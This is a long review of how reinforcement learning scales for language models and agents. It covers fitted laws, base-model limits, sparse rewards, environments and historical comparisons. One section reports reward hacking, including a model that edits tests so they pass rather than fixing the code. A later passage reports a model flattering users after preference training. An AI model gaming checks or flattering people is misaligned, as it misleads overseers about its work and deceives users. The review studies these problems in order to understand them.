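Khatri and colleagues tested their models on problems from the same collection as the training set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used outside benchmarks and compared the two laws directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, in two separate runs, one on 48,000 maths problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

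Over the first 200 steps, the log-sigmoid and log-linear laws fit almost equally well. On the AIME competition, for example, they explained 98.1% and 98.2% of the variation in the maths-only run's scores, respectively. After step 200, the maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The maths-and-code run flattened, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its average score and its scores on the maths and planning benchmarks.

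The run that flattened had improved faster in the fitted range, gaining about 22 points on AIME for each tenfold increase in compute, against 13 for the maths-only run. This is only one pair of runs, but it fits the log-sigmoid picture, in which a steeper curve starts to flatten at lower compute. A steep early slope doesn't by itself show that a run has much improvement left.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why both laws work over a short range. In their simplified model of RL, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. For one coding problem, for example, some of its solutions compared every pair of numbers, while others sorted the numbers and used a binary search. RL makes the language model more likely to pick strategies that lead to correct answers. Once it carries out each strategy about as well as it ever will, its score depends only on how often it picks a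 valid one.

That probability follows a smooth curve as training continues, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Cheng and colleagues prove that the error of either law shrinks at least as fast as the square of the stretch's width, so halving the width cuts the upper bound on the error to about a quarter. In one of their examples, the probability of a valid strategy rises from 65% to 95%, and the log-sigmoid law is off by at most about 4.9 percentage points and the log-linear law by at most about 1.8. The proof assumes a single training problem and a fixed skill at carrying out strategies. It explains why both laws fit so well, but it gives no reason to prefer either one for forecasts.

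The fitted ceilings are therefore unreliable. For the maths-and-code run on the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark, measuring compute in GPU-hours gives a ceiling of 48.5%, while measuring it in training steps gives 38.0% from the same scores. For the maths-only run on an easier maths benchmark, the best-fitting ceiling was 100%, the highest the method allowed. Predictions for coding and planning were also less reliable than those for maths.

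### How the base model changes the curve

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the same maths training on seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found a power law in the error rate L, the share of problems the model gets wrong:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures learning efficiency. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If k were 0.1, an error rate of 60% would fall to 48%, then 38%, then 30%. Each gain is smaller than the last, but the error rate keeps falling toward zero.

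Larger models learned more efficiently, but efficiency improved little beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues describe the learning efficiency of a model with N parameters as k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N), which rises towards a maximum K_max as N grows and is half of K_max when N = N₀. The formula, fitted to the smaller models, correctly predicted the efficiency of the largest. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one because a smaller model can take more training steps.

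Tan and colleagues' power law, which has no ceiling below 100%, conflicts with ScaleRL, where a power law badly overestimated the final score. The most likely reason is that Tan and colleagues stopped much earlier. Their runs used up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, thousands of times less than the RL training of R1, and may never have reached the point where gains level off. The gains were also narrow. Training on maths improved other maths benchmarks but hardly helped with coding or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

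If making a model bigger no longer speeds up its learning, better pretraining may still help. When Shen and colleagues pretrained models on chess games for longer, the RL slope rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Model size had a weaker effect. Pretraining loss also predicted the score after RL, with a rank correlation that rose from 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute to 0.99 at the largest. Differences between base models therefore persisted through long RL runs.

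Shen and colleagues used the log-linear law because most of their runs ended before the curve began to flatten, so they could not estimate a ceiling from the data. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models were long enough, and in those runs a lower pretraining loss also went with a higher ceiling. On easy puzzles, the strongest models came close to the maximum score and their slopes shrank, so the benefit of more pretraining was visible only on sufficiently hard tests.

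### Curves from large developers and agentic RL

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) includes two RL charts for a commercial model. On the training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1 or 16 attempts) rose log-linearly with the number of training steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. The accompanying text gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell what range the charts cover or compare the slope with other models. Using steps instead of compute probably changes the shape little, since Cheng and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between the logarithms of the two.

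Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement over thousands of RL steps for a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Separate runs covered agentic coding and science and maths. The agentic coding curve is one of the few public curves for agentic RL at a large scale, and it shows the share of real software bugs that the model fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test.

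Microsoft's engineers changed the training setup several times while the scores climbed. They capped answers at 8,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. At each step they trained only on problems that the model currently solved between 10% and 80% of the time, so the set of problems shifted as the model improved. They also replaced the base model during the science and maths run. To carry progress over, they trained the new base model to imitate about a million successful solutions from the old run, then resumed RL. They used the same procedure to recover runs that had collapsed because of numerical errors.

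The log-linear climb therefore doesn't contradict ScaleRL, because a log-sigmoid curve describes a run whose setup stays fixed. Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers and a stronger base model each raise the ceiling, and Microsoft repeatedly made both changes. Microsoft's chart shows what a team can achieve by improving a run as it goes.

*Agent-World* (2026) measures how agents' scores depend on the variety of their training tasks. It increased the number of training environments, which are simulated settings with their own tools and data, from none to about 2,000. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest improvements came between 10 and 500 environments, and the step from 500 to 2,000 added less.

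*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) separates the effects of data variety and quantity. Its 849 models learned by imitating worked examples, so the results may not carry over fully to RL. Adding apps and richer data raised the fitted ceiling, while adding tasks within each app changed how fast the models approached it. For the largest training runs, a law that included the mix of data was off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.17 for a law that used only the amount.

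Some flattening comes from measuring progress as a success rate. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that success rates level off as agents get more training data, but that −log(success rate) keeps falling along a power law. With natural logarithms, a success rate of 20% corresponds to 1.61. Halving that value three times gives success rates of 45%, 67% and 82%, so equal proportional progress on the log scale adds fewer percentage points each time.

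*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) studied game-playing agents that are not language models. It used small runs to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute, a much larger extrapolation than in the language-model studies. The predictions worked much better for Elo, the rating system used in chess, than for the average game score. This suggests that RL can be hard to predict partly because of how performance is measured.

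However, changing the scale doesn't remove every plateau. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed agents as they worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours each and learned from the results of their own attempts. Their average progress across the tasks fitted a log-sigmoid curve closely and a log-linear one much less well. The study plotted progress against time spent on the task and involved no RL training, so the same shape can arise when an agent exhausts what it can learn from one task.

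### Why one run's ceiling is not a ceiling for RL

Khatri and colleagues note that the log-sigmoid law applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training data. A in their formula is the ceiling for one recipe on one set of tasks. A new algorithm, base model or set of tasks starts a new curve with its own ceiling.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that a fitted ceiling can be far below what the same base model can reach with other training. On AIME, the fitted ceiling for the maths-only run was 36%. The other run, with the same base model and 5,000 added coding problems, had reached 46% by step 200. A third version, trained to imitate about 40,000 solutions from a larger model, scored 63%. RL could have continued from any of these starting points.

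A series of saturating curves can produce a straight line. The first recipe in the table below is the one from the worked example. The second has a ceiling of 0.80 and a halfway point of 10,000 GPU-hours, and its other values are the same.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | First recipe | Second recipe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
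| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best available score rises by 0.16, 0.16 and 0.18, although the first recipe has almost stopped improving by the end. Someone who followed only the first recipe would conclude that RL had saturated, even though the best scores show no sign of it.

The straight line lasts only as long as developers keep finding better recipes. If each new recipe raised the ceiling by less than the one before, the best scores would flatten too, and a single run's curve can't show whether that is about to happen. New recipes also tend to need more compute. In ScaleRL, longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 0.035 but multiplied the compute needed to reach the halfway point by more than four. The larger base model raised the ceiling by 0.10 and multiplied that compute by only 1.7, though this leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model.

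## What could limit RL on long agent tasks?

New recipes can keep scores rising after any single run has flattened, but only while RL has a base model that sometimes succeeds, feedback that separates good attempts from bad ones, and tasks the model has not yet mastered. Any of these could run short, and all three are harder to provide for tasks that take an agent hours or days than for maths problems.

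### Does the base model set the limit?

With the standard RL algorithm, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. RL might therefore only make the model more reliable on problems that its base model could already solve in a few of many attempts. If so, the gains would end once the model could solve those problems in one attempt.

Pass@N is a way to test this. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

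Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, the model solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts (N) | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's average | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 50% |

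RL nearly triples the one-shot score, but the base model overtakes the trained one at seven attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when each had one attempt, but the base models typically caught up when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, Pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while Pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

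Six RL algorithms gave similar results, but distillation differed. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's solutions did better than its base model at both small and large N. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods draw on reasoning the base model already has, while learning from a stronger teacher can add to it.

One objection is that Pass@N can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every N up to 1,024. It gained little on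 two easier maths tests and nothing on Minerva, which includes physics problems and answers in forms that the training data lacked.

Wen and colleagues used another AI model to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some verdicts by hand, but it still makes mistakes. Lucky guesses also can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's rare correct answers on AIME and found at least one sound solution for five of six problems. They saw the same crossover in coding, where a guess almost never passes every test.

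Nvidia's ProRL project suggested that most experiments end too early, since runs of a few hundred steps leave a model too little time to find new ways of reasoning. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) supports this argument. ProRL trained for thousands of steps and reported broader coverage, with the largest gains generally on tasks where the base model was weak.

ProRL's gains eventually levelled off too. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, continued training a ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Another 134 hours of the original method raised its maths score from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, the maths score reached 63.0 after 174 hours, and the coding score rose from 52.0 to 54.2. The algorithm was therefore partly responsible for the plateau, but changing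 it raised scores by only a point or two.

### How RL can both widen and narrow coverage

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through a training run. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

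The researchers attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1/8, which makes Pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its Pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, and rare solutions to other problems can disappear. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training set, average Pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

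When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its Pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. Training had no correct answers to reinforce, so it worked by making wrong answers less likely. The result shows that a fall in total coverage can hide real gains, though the experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in one model. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on maths raised its Pass@1 on BoxNet puzzles from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On several maths tests, Pass@1 rose but Pass@1024 fell. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the change in coverage on one programming test.

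Their explanation is that Pass@N depends mostly on problems the model solves about once in N attempts. If RL makes a rare but successful strategy more common, the model becomes more likely to solve these problems within N attempts. If RL favours strategies that don't work on them, the model becomes less likely to solve them. Average accuracy can rise in both cases, and neither requires the model to learn a new strategy.

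Cheng and colleagues compared the base and RL-trained models' answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per model for each question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. On one coding problem, 11 of the RL-trained model's 16 answers used a binary search, while none of the base model's did.

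A strategy's absence from 16 base model samples is weak evidence that the strategy is new. If the base model uses a strategy in 2% of its answers, 16 samples have a 72% chance of missing it. The finding is consistent with the model either learning new strategies or making rare ones common.

### Why long tasks may be different

On long tasks, the distinction between a new ability and better reliability matters less. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so its Pass@1024 is 2.7%. If RL raises the rate to 99% per step, the model succeeds in 37% of single attempts. It can now finish a task that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

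Real agents can recover from many mistakes, and RL seems to help most with recovery. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on coding, tool use, database queries and a grid game. Unlike the maths models, the RL-trained agents beat their base models at every N tested. But when both models faced the same situation in the coding task, the RL-trained model chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. Just after the researchers deliberately inserted an error, it chose the better action 67.3% of the time. It finished 38.5% of the tasks with inserted errors, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

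The advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the agents had few turns. That matters for work such as bank transfers, where an agent can't undo a bad action. Much of the measured gain from agentic RL may therefore depend on settings that let agents try again after a mistake.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that only the RL-trained agent could solve. They used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave the trained model and its base model 64 attempts each at every test question. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model couldn't and failed one that the base model could solve. On maths problems, which the training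 didn't cover, each model solved three that the other couldn't.

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is more informative. The base model could solve 77 of the sequential questions, the model after RL could solve 81, and a copy trained on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems could solve 73.

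The experiments suggest that the base model limits what RL can achieve without setting a hard ceiling, and that it limits agents less than maths. They all used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less RL compute than a frontier developer has. The limit also changes at the frontier, because developers keep moving to stronger base models, which gained more from RL in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

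### How much can one pass or fail teach?

An agent can work for hours and receive only one grade at the end. Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this makes RL a very slow way to learn. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, whereas in RL with a pass-or-fail grader, it may write a million tokens before receiving a grade.

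The gap can be calculated in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A pass-or-fail result carries

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the chance of success. This reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 50% and shrinks as the result becomes easier to predict. Ord puts pretraining at about 3 bits per token for most of its length, since a partly trained model can already guess much of the text.

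| Type of training | Tokens per result | Chance of success | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | | 3,000,000 |
| RL on a hard maths problem | 10,000 | 50% | 100 |
| RL on a long agent task | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 |
| RL on a long agent task | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.47 |
| RL on a long agent task | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.08 |

Ord guesses that an agent needs about a million tokens for a task that takes a person about an hour and a half, which was o3's time horizon. If a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens, each token yields half as much information, so the problem grows as agents improve and take on longer tasks.

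Ord points out that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that not all information is equally useful. Much of the information in pretraining data is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

RL may also need little information, because the base model already has most of the strategies it needs. Choosing the best of 1,000 known strategies takes only about 10 bits. This explanation fits the evidence that RL mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Teaching a model a large body of new facts through pass-or-fail results would be far harder.

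A single reward for the whole task also doesn't show which steps helped. If an agent fixes a bug after 100 steps, a standard algorithm reinforces the useless steps along with the useful ones. This may explain why, in a coding experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the reward for completed tasks rose throughout training while the average quality of individual steps slowly fell.

### Ways to get more from each attempt

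Partial credit is the simplest remedy. If a grader reports how many of 20 tests a program passes, the 21 possible results can carry up to 4.4 bits instead of one. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained score, so partial credit helps but can't close a millionfold gap.

Rewarding individual steps could provide more information. A task with 1,000 separately graded steps could return up to 1,000 bits, and the grades would show which steps to reinforce. But steps are hard to grade accurately. In the grid game, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move, and rewards based on those values largely removed the agent's weakness when it had few turns. On a tool-use test where no such calculation was available, two methods that estimated the value of steps did no better than ordinary RL when turns were limited.

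Easier starting tasks make each result less predictable. If a model has a 1% success rate, all eight attempts at a problem fail 92% of the time, and the standard algorithm learns nothing from those attempts. At a 20% success rate, all eight fail only 17% of the time. Microsoft applied this principle by continually matching the problems to its model's current ability.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average Pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model supplied outside knowledge, so this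 isn't evidence that RL alone can take a model beyond what its base model can do. But about 20 solutions per round were enough to make problems that had been too hard useful for RL.

Making more attempts per problem also raises the share of attempts that the algorithm can learn from. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, that share rose from 41% to 62% when they moved from 16 attempts per problem to 512. This approach suits short problems better than long ones, because 512 attempts at a million-token task would take 512 million tokens. Developers can avoid some of that token use when skills learned in shorter attempts carry over to longer ones, as Tillman observed in some models.

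Results since Ord's essay suggest that information has not been a tight limit so far. In METR's tests, the best agents have progressed from tasks of about an hour and a half to tasks of about a working week. If token use grew in proportion to task length, the information per token from a pass-or-fail grader fell by a factor of about 27, yet agents kept improving. Better base models contributed to this progress, so it doesn't show how efficiently agents learned from RL.

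Time may become a bigger problem than information. If each attempt takes 12 hours and a run needs 1,000 updates in sequence, the run lasts 500 days. Developers can run many attempts in parallel and train on attempts from slightly older versions of the model, but they can't speed up every process that an agent has to wait for. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) expect RL to advance more slowly in biology, manufacturing and materials science, where training can go only as fast as the physical experiments.

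### Building environments and graders

An RL environment is the setting in which a model acts and receives feedback. For a bug-fixing task, it consists of a working copy of the project, the project's tools and hidden tests. Developers need to run many copies of the environment at once, restart them after crashes and stop agents from getting out of them. A web-browsing environment is harder to maintain because real sites block automated visitors unpredictably.

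Suitable tasks are also scarce. According to Patel and AJ, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers in one stage of RL for its Qwen model, but finding them took a lot of filtering and many trial runs. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and together the questions had to cover many subjects. AI developers also recruit people with science PhDs to write questions and marking guides.

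The cost of building a task depends largely on how much expert time it takes. Suppose a specialist who earns $100 an hour needs 20 hours to write and test one long task and its grader, for a total of $2,000. If the model makes 16 attempts of a million tokens each, at $10 per million, one round of training on the task costs $160 and ten rounds cost $1,600. At these prices, building the task costs about as much as using it, so a cheap grader could cost more overall if its faults waste the compute. A simulated office or online shop would cost much more to build, but developers could reuse it for many tasks.

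Training tasks also become less useful as the model learns to solve them. In Chen and colleagues' run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Success on the training problems kept rising after the fifth pass, but accuracy on separate test problems stayed at about 72%. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks to keep making progress, and each new set takes more expertise to write and check.

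### How models exploit faulty graders

RL reinforces whatever behavior the grader rewards, even when the grader is wrong. AI researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking. Engineers once rewarded a robot arm for raising the bottom face of a red block, intending it to stack the block on a blue one, but the arm turned the red block upside down instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made a program's tests pass by editing the tests instead of fixing the program.

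Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to grader exploits. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem it can't solve, and one scores 1 by exploiting a fault in the grader while the rest score 0. The average score is 1/16, so the algorithm reinforces the exploit with a weight of +0.94 and slightly discourages the other 15 attempts. Because no legitimate solution earns a reward, the exploit can become common quickly. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to find an exploit.

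Patel and AJ say Anthropic substantially reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring during training. These fixes take skilled work, and engineers often discover a fault only after a model has exploited it.

A fault that is harder to spot is that a grader that checks only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach it. After 180 steps in one of Wen and colleagues' runs, the model appeared to solve most of the easier training questions almost perfectly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. Patel and AJ suspect that rewards of this kind made o3 more prone to inventing facts, but they did not test this.

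Graders can also be too strict. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored better when the grader accepted a correct answer in any of the marked positions in a response. Some of the early gain from RL therefore comes from learning to present answers in the expected form. This helps users, but a model can only learn it once, so the gain from it should fade as training continues.

### Can AI build its own training tasks?

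Developers already use models for part of this work, including generating practice problems, discarding unsuitable ones and grading answers. Patel and AJ expect better models to become better graders for the next round of RL. Researchers have also synthesised the apps and data that make up an environment, as in the tool-use study with 849 models.

Generated tasks are easiest to trust when a computer can check them. For a bug-fixing task, the hidden tests should fail on the broken program and pass on a known repair. A developer can check this automatically for thousands of tasks. But tests that pass this check may still accept a bad repair, and if one model writes both the task and the grader, the same errors may go unnoticed in both.

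Adding more environments may not be enough, since doing so brought diminishing returns in *Agent-World*. Even if AI removed much of the labour cost of building environments, developers could still lack ones from which models can learn something new. There is much better public evidence on AI's role in writing and grading tasks than on the quality of whole environments built without human help, so it is unclear how far automation has eased this limit at the leading developers.

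### Carrying skills over to tasks that are hard to check

Most work has no answer key. A business plan, for example, can be good in many ways, and its results may take years to appear. If RL on maths and software improves judgement in general, developers don't need a grader for every profession. Otherwise, progress in each profession depends on finding a way to grade its work.

Ord expects limited transfer from the tasks used in RL to other tasks. RL produced superhuman players of Go and Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining teaches models about thousands of subjects that nobody specifically had in mind, whereas RL trains them on tasks that developers choose. Ord therefore predicts that models will keep improving on those tasks but gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

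Small experiments mostly support this caution. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside maths. Adding coding problems improved Qwen's coding but did not bring gains everywhere. Tan and colleagues' maths runs also produced narrow gains. Each experiment trained on only one or two subjects, so they are a poor guide to training a much larger model on many.

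Commercial models offer some examples of wider transfer. OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, which Patel and AJ say it was not explicitly trained to do. But the answer can be checked, and the task uses skills o3 had practised, such as using tools and reasoning in several steps. The example is therefore better evidence of transfer between checkable tasks than of transfer to tasks that require judgement.

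Developers can also apply RL directly to tasks that have no answer key. In one method, a second model grades each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. OpenAI used rubrics to train models on which requests to refuse, and reported that the training carried over well to unfamiliar safety scenarios. It also trained Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from online sources, on a mix of rubric-graded tasks and tasks with checkable answers.

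Rubrics and human approval can both reward work that only looks good. RL on users' preferences contributed to a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes that models learn to reason from expert demonstrations instead. This avoids the need for a grader, but someone has to supply the demonstrations, and they are scarcest for work that no expert does well.

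Researchers who train these models are more optimistic than Ord about transfer. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that RL already generalises in practice. Millidge therefore considers it unlikely that AI will excel at everything people put into a training environment but still fall short in the real world. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed that poor generalisation was the most likely technical obstacle, and added that models still have worse judgement than people in some areas and can't check their own work well enough.

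Weak self-checking is a particular problem when models grade work against rubrics, because a model that misses the flaws in its own business plan may also miss them in another model's. Better graders could solve this problem, but developers would need independent evidence that the grades are right, such as expert reviews or the plan's eventual results. Both take longer and cost more than running tests, so RL is likely to improve this kind of work more slowly than it has improved mathematics and programming.

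## How did earlier machine-learning methods mature?

RL on language models has only about two years of public results, too few to show how the method will mature. Deep networks for image recognition, RL for games and language-model pretraining have longer records. For each, we can ask how much of the gain came in the first two years, whether compute, data or algorithms drove the later gains, and whether scores flattened because the method had stopped improving or because the benchmark could no longer measure improvement.

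### Image recognition after AlexNet

Every year from 2010 to 2017, research teams competed to label photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that people had sorted into categories. The contest used 1,000 of these categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge with AlexNet, a deep neural network with 60 million parameters. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used older techniques. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks.

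The table combines the contest's winning errors with a measure of training computation. The errors come from *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which charts them for the whole contest. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained published networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and counted the operations this took. The last column gives the largest reduction in operations available by the end of each year.

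| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Compute saving at AlexNet's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 1 (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 1 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 4.3 times |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 47% | 4.3 times |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | 4.3 times |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 21 times |
| 2018 | no contest | | 25 times |
| 2019 | no contest | | 44 times |

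The error fell by 9.7 percentage points in the two years after AlexNet, which is 69% of the total fall from 2012 to 2017. The gains look much steadier as proportions. On a logarithmic scale, those two years account for 45% of the fall, compared with 40% if the rate had been constant over the five years.

The contest stopped being a useful measure of progress before deep networks stopped improving. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained human's error at about 5%, and the 2015 winner, ResNet, was the first to beat that. The organisers held the last contest in 2017. On a stricter measure that allows only one guess per photograph, the error fell by 27.6 percentage points between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger and later network. Half of that fall came after ResNet-50, a network from the same family as the 2015 winner.

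The compute needed to match AlexNet also kept falling. It fell tenfold between 2016 and 2019, when the winning error rate on ImageNet had little room left to fall. Hernandez and Brown found that it fell 44-fold over the seven years to 2019, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improvements at the original pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost about 11-fold.

The estimated rate depends on the comparison. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after about two-thirds of its training, and if its makers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) later fitted a statistical model to published results for more than a hundred networks and found a shorter halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. In this model, the halving time is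 almost eight months for a target of 60% accuracy but less than one month for a target of 88%, because older networks would need enormous amounts of compute to reach the higher target.

Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a changing one. Their nine-month estimate is therefore an average, and is not evidence of whether progress slowed.

They also estimated that better algorithms contributed about 65% of the gains between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and more compute about 35%. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, they attributed 34% to algorithms, 41% to compute and 25% to additional data. Deep networks improved at first mainly because researchers learned how to build them, and later mainly because developers trained them with more compute and more images.

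### Atari games

In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned to play dozens of Atari video games from screen images. Researchers adopted 57 games as a standard test and scored agents on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compared the published training curves. The most experience any project gave its agent on one game rose 450-fold in about five years, from 200 million frames to 90 billion. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), 200 million frames is 38.5 days of play at normal speed, so 90 billion is more than 47 years. Simulators run far faster, and one agent got through 20 billion frames in 12 hours.

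The record median score doubled about every 12 months. Among agents limited to 200 million frames of experience, it doubled about every 23 months. Dorner therefore attributes roughly half of the progress to additional experience and the rest to better algorithms and more compute per frame. The experience needed to reach a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months.

These averages hide long pauses. After quick improvements in 2015, there was almost no progress in 2016, and an algorithm published more than a year and a half after the previous leader was only slightly more efficient. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements and needed a new idea to create more. An observer at the end of 2016 could reasonably have concluded that the method would not improve much further.

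*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human tester on all 57 games. The agent passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, about 6% of the 78 billion it needed to do so on the last one, Skiing. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of a run, so it is hard for the agent to learn that missing an early gate added to its time. Language-model agents face the same difficulty when a task lasting many hours ends in a single grade.

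*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent that reached human-level play with 1/200 of the experience Agent57 needed. After 200 million frames of training, MEME scored higher on Asterix and Asteroids than Agent57 did after 90 billion, but it scored less than a fifth as much on Alien.

Agents that beat the human testers could still improve at the games, because the testers had practised for only about two hours. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead compares agents with human world records. Agent57's median score on this measure is 44%, and a later agent, LBC, has a median of 65%.

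### Atari with two hours of practice

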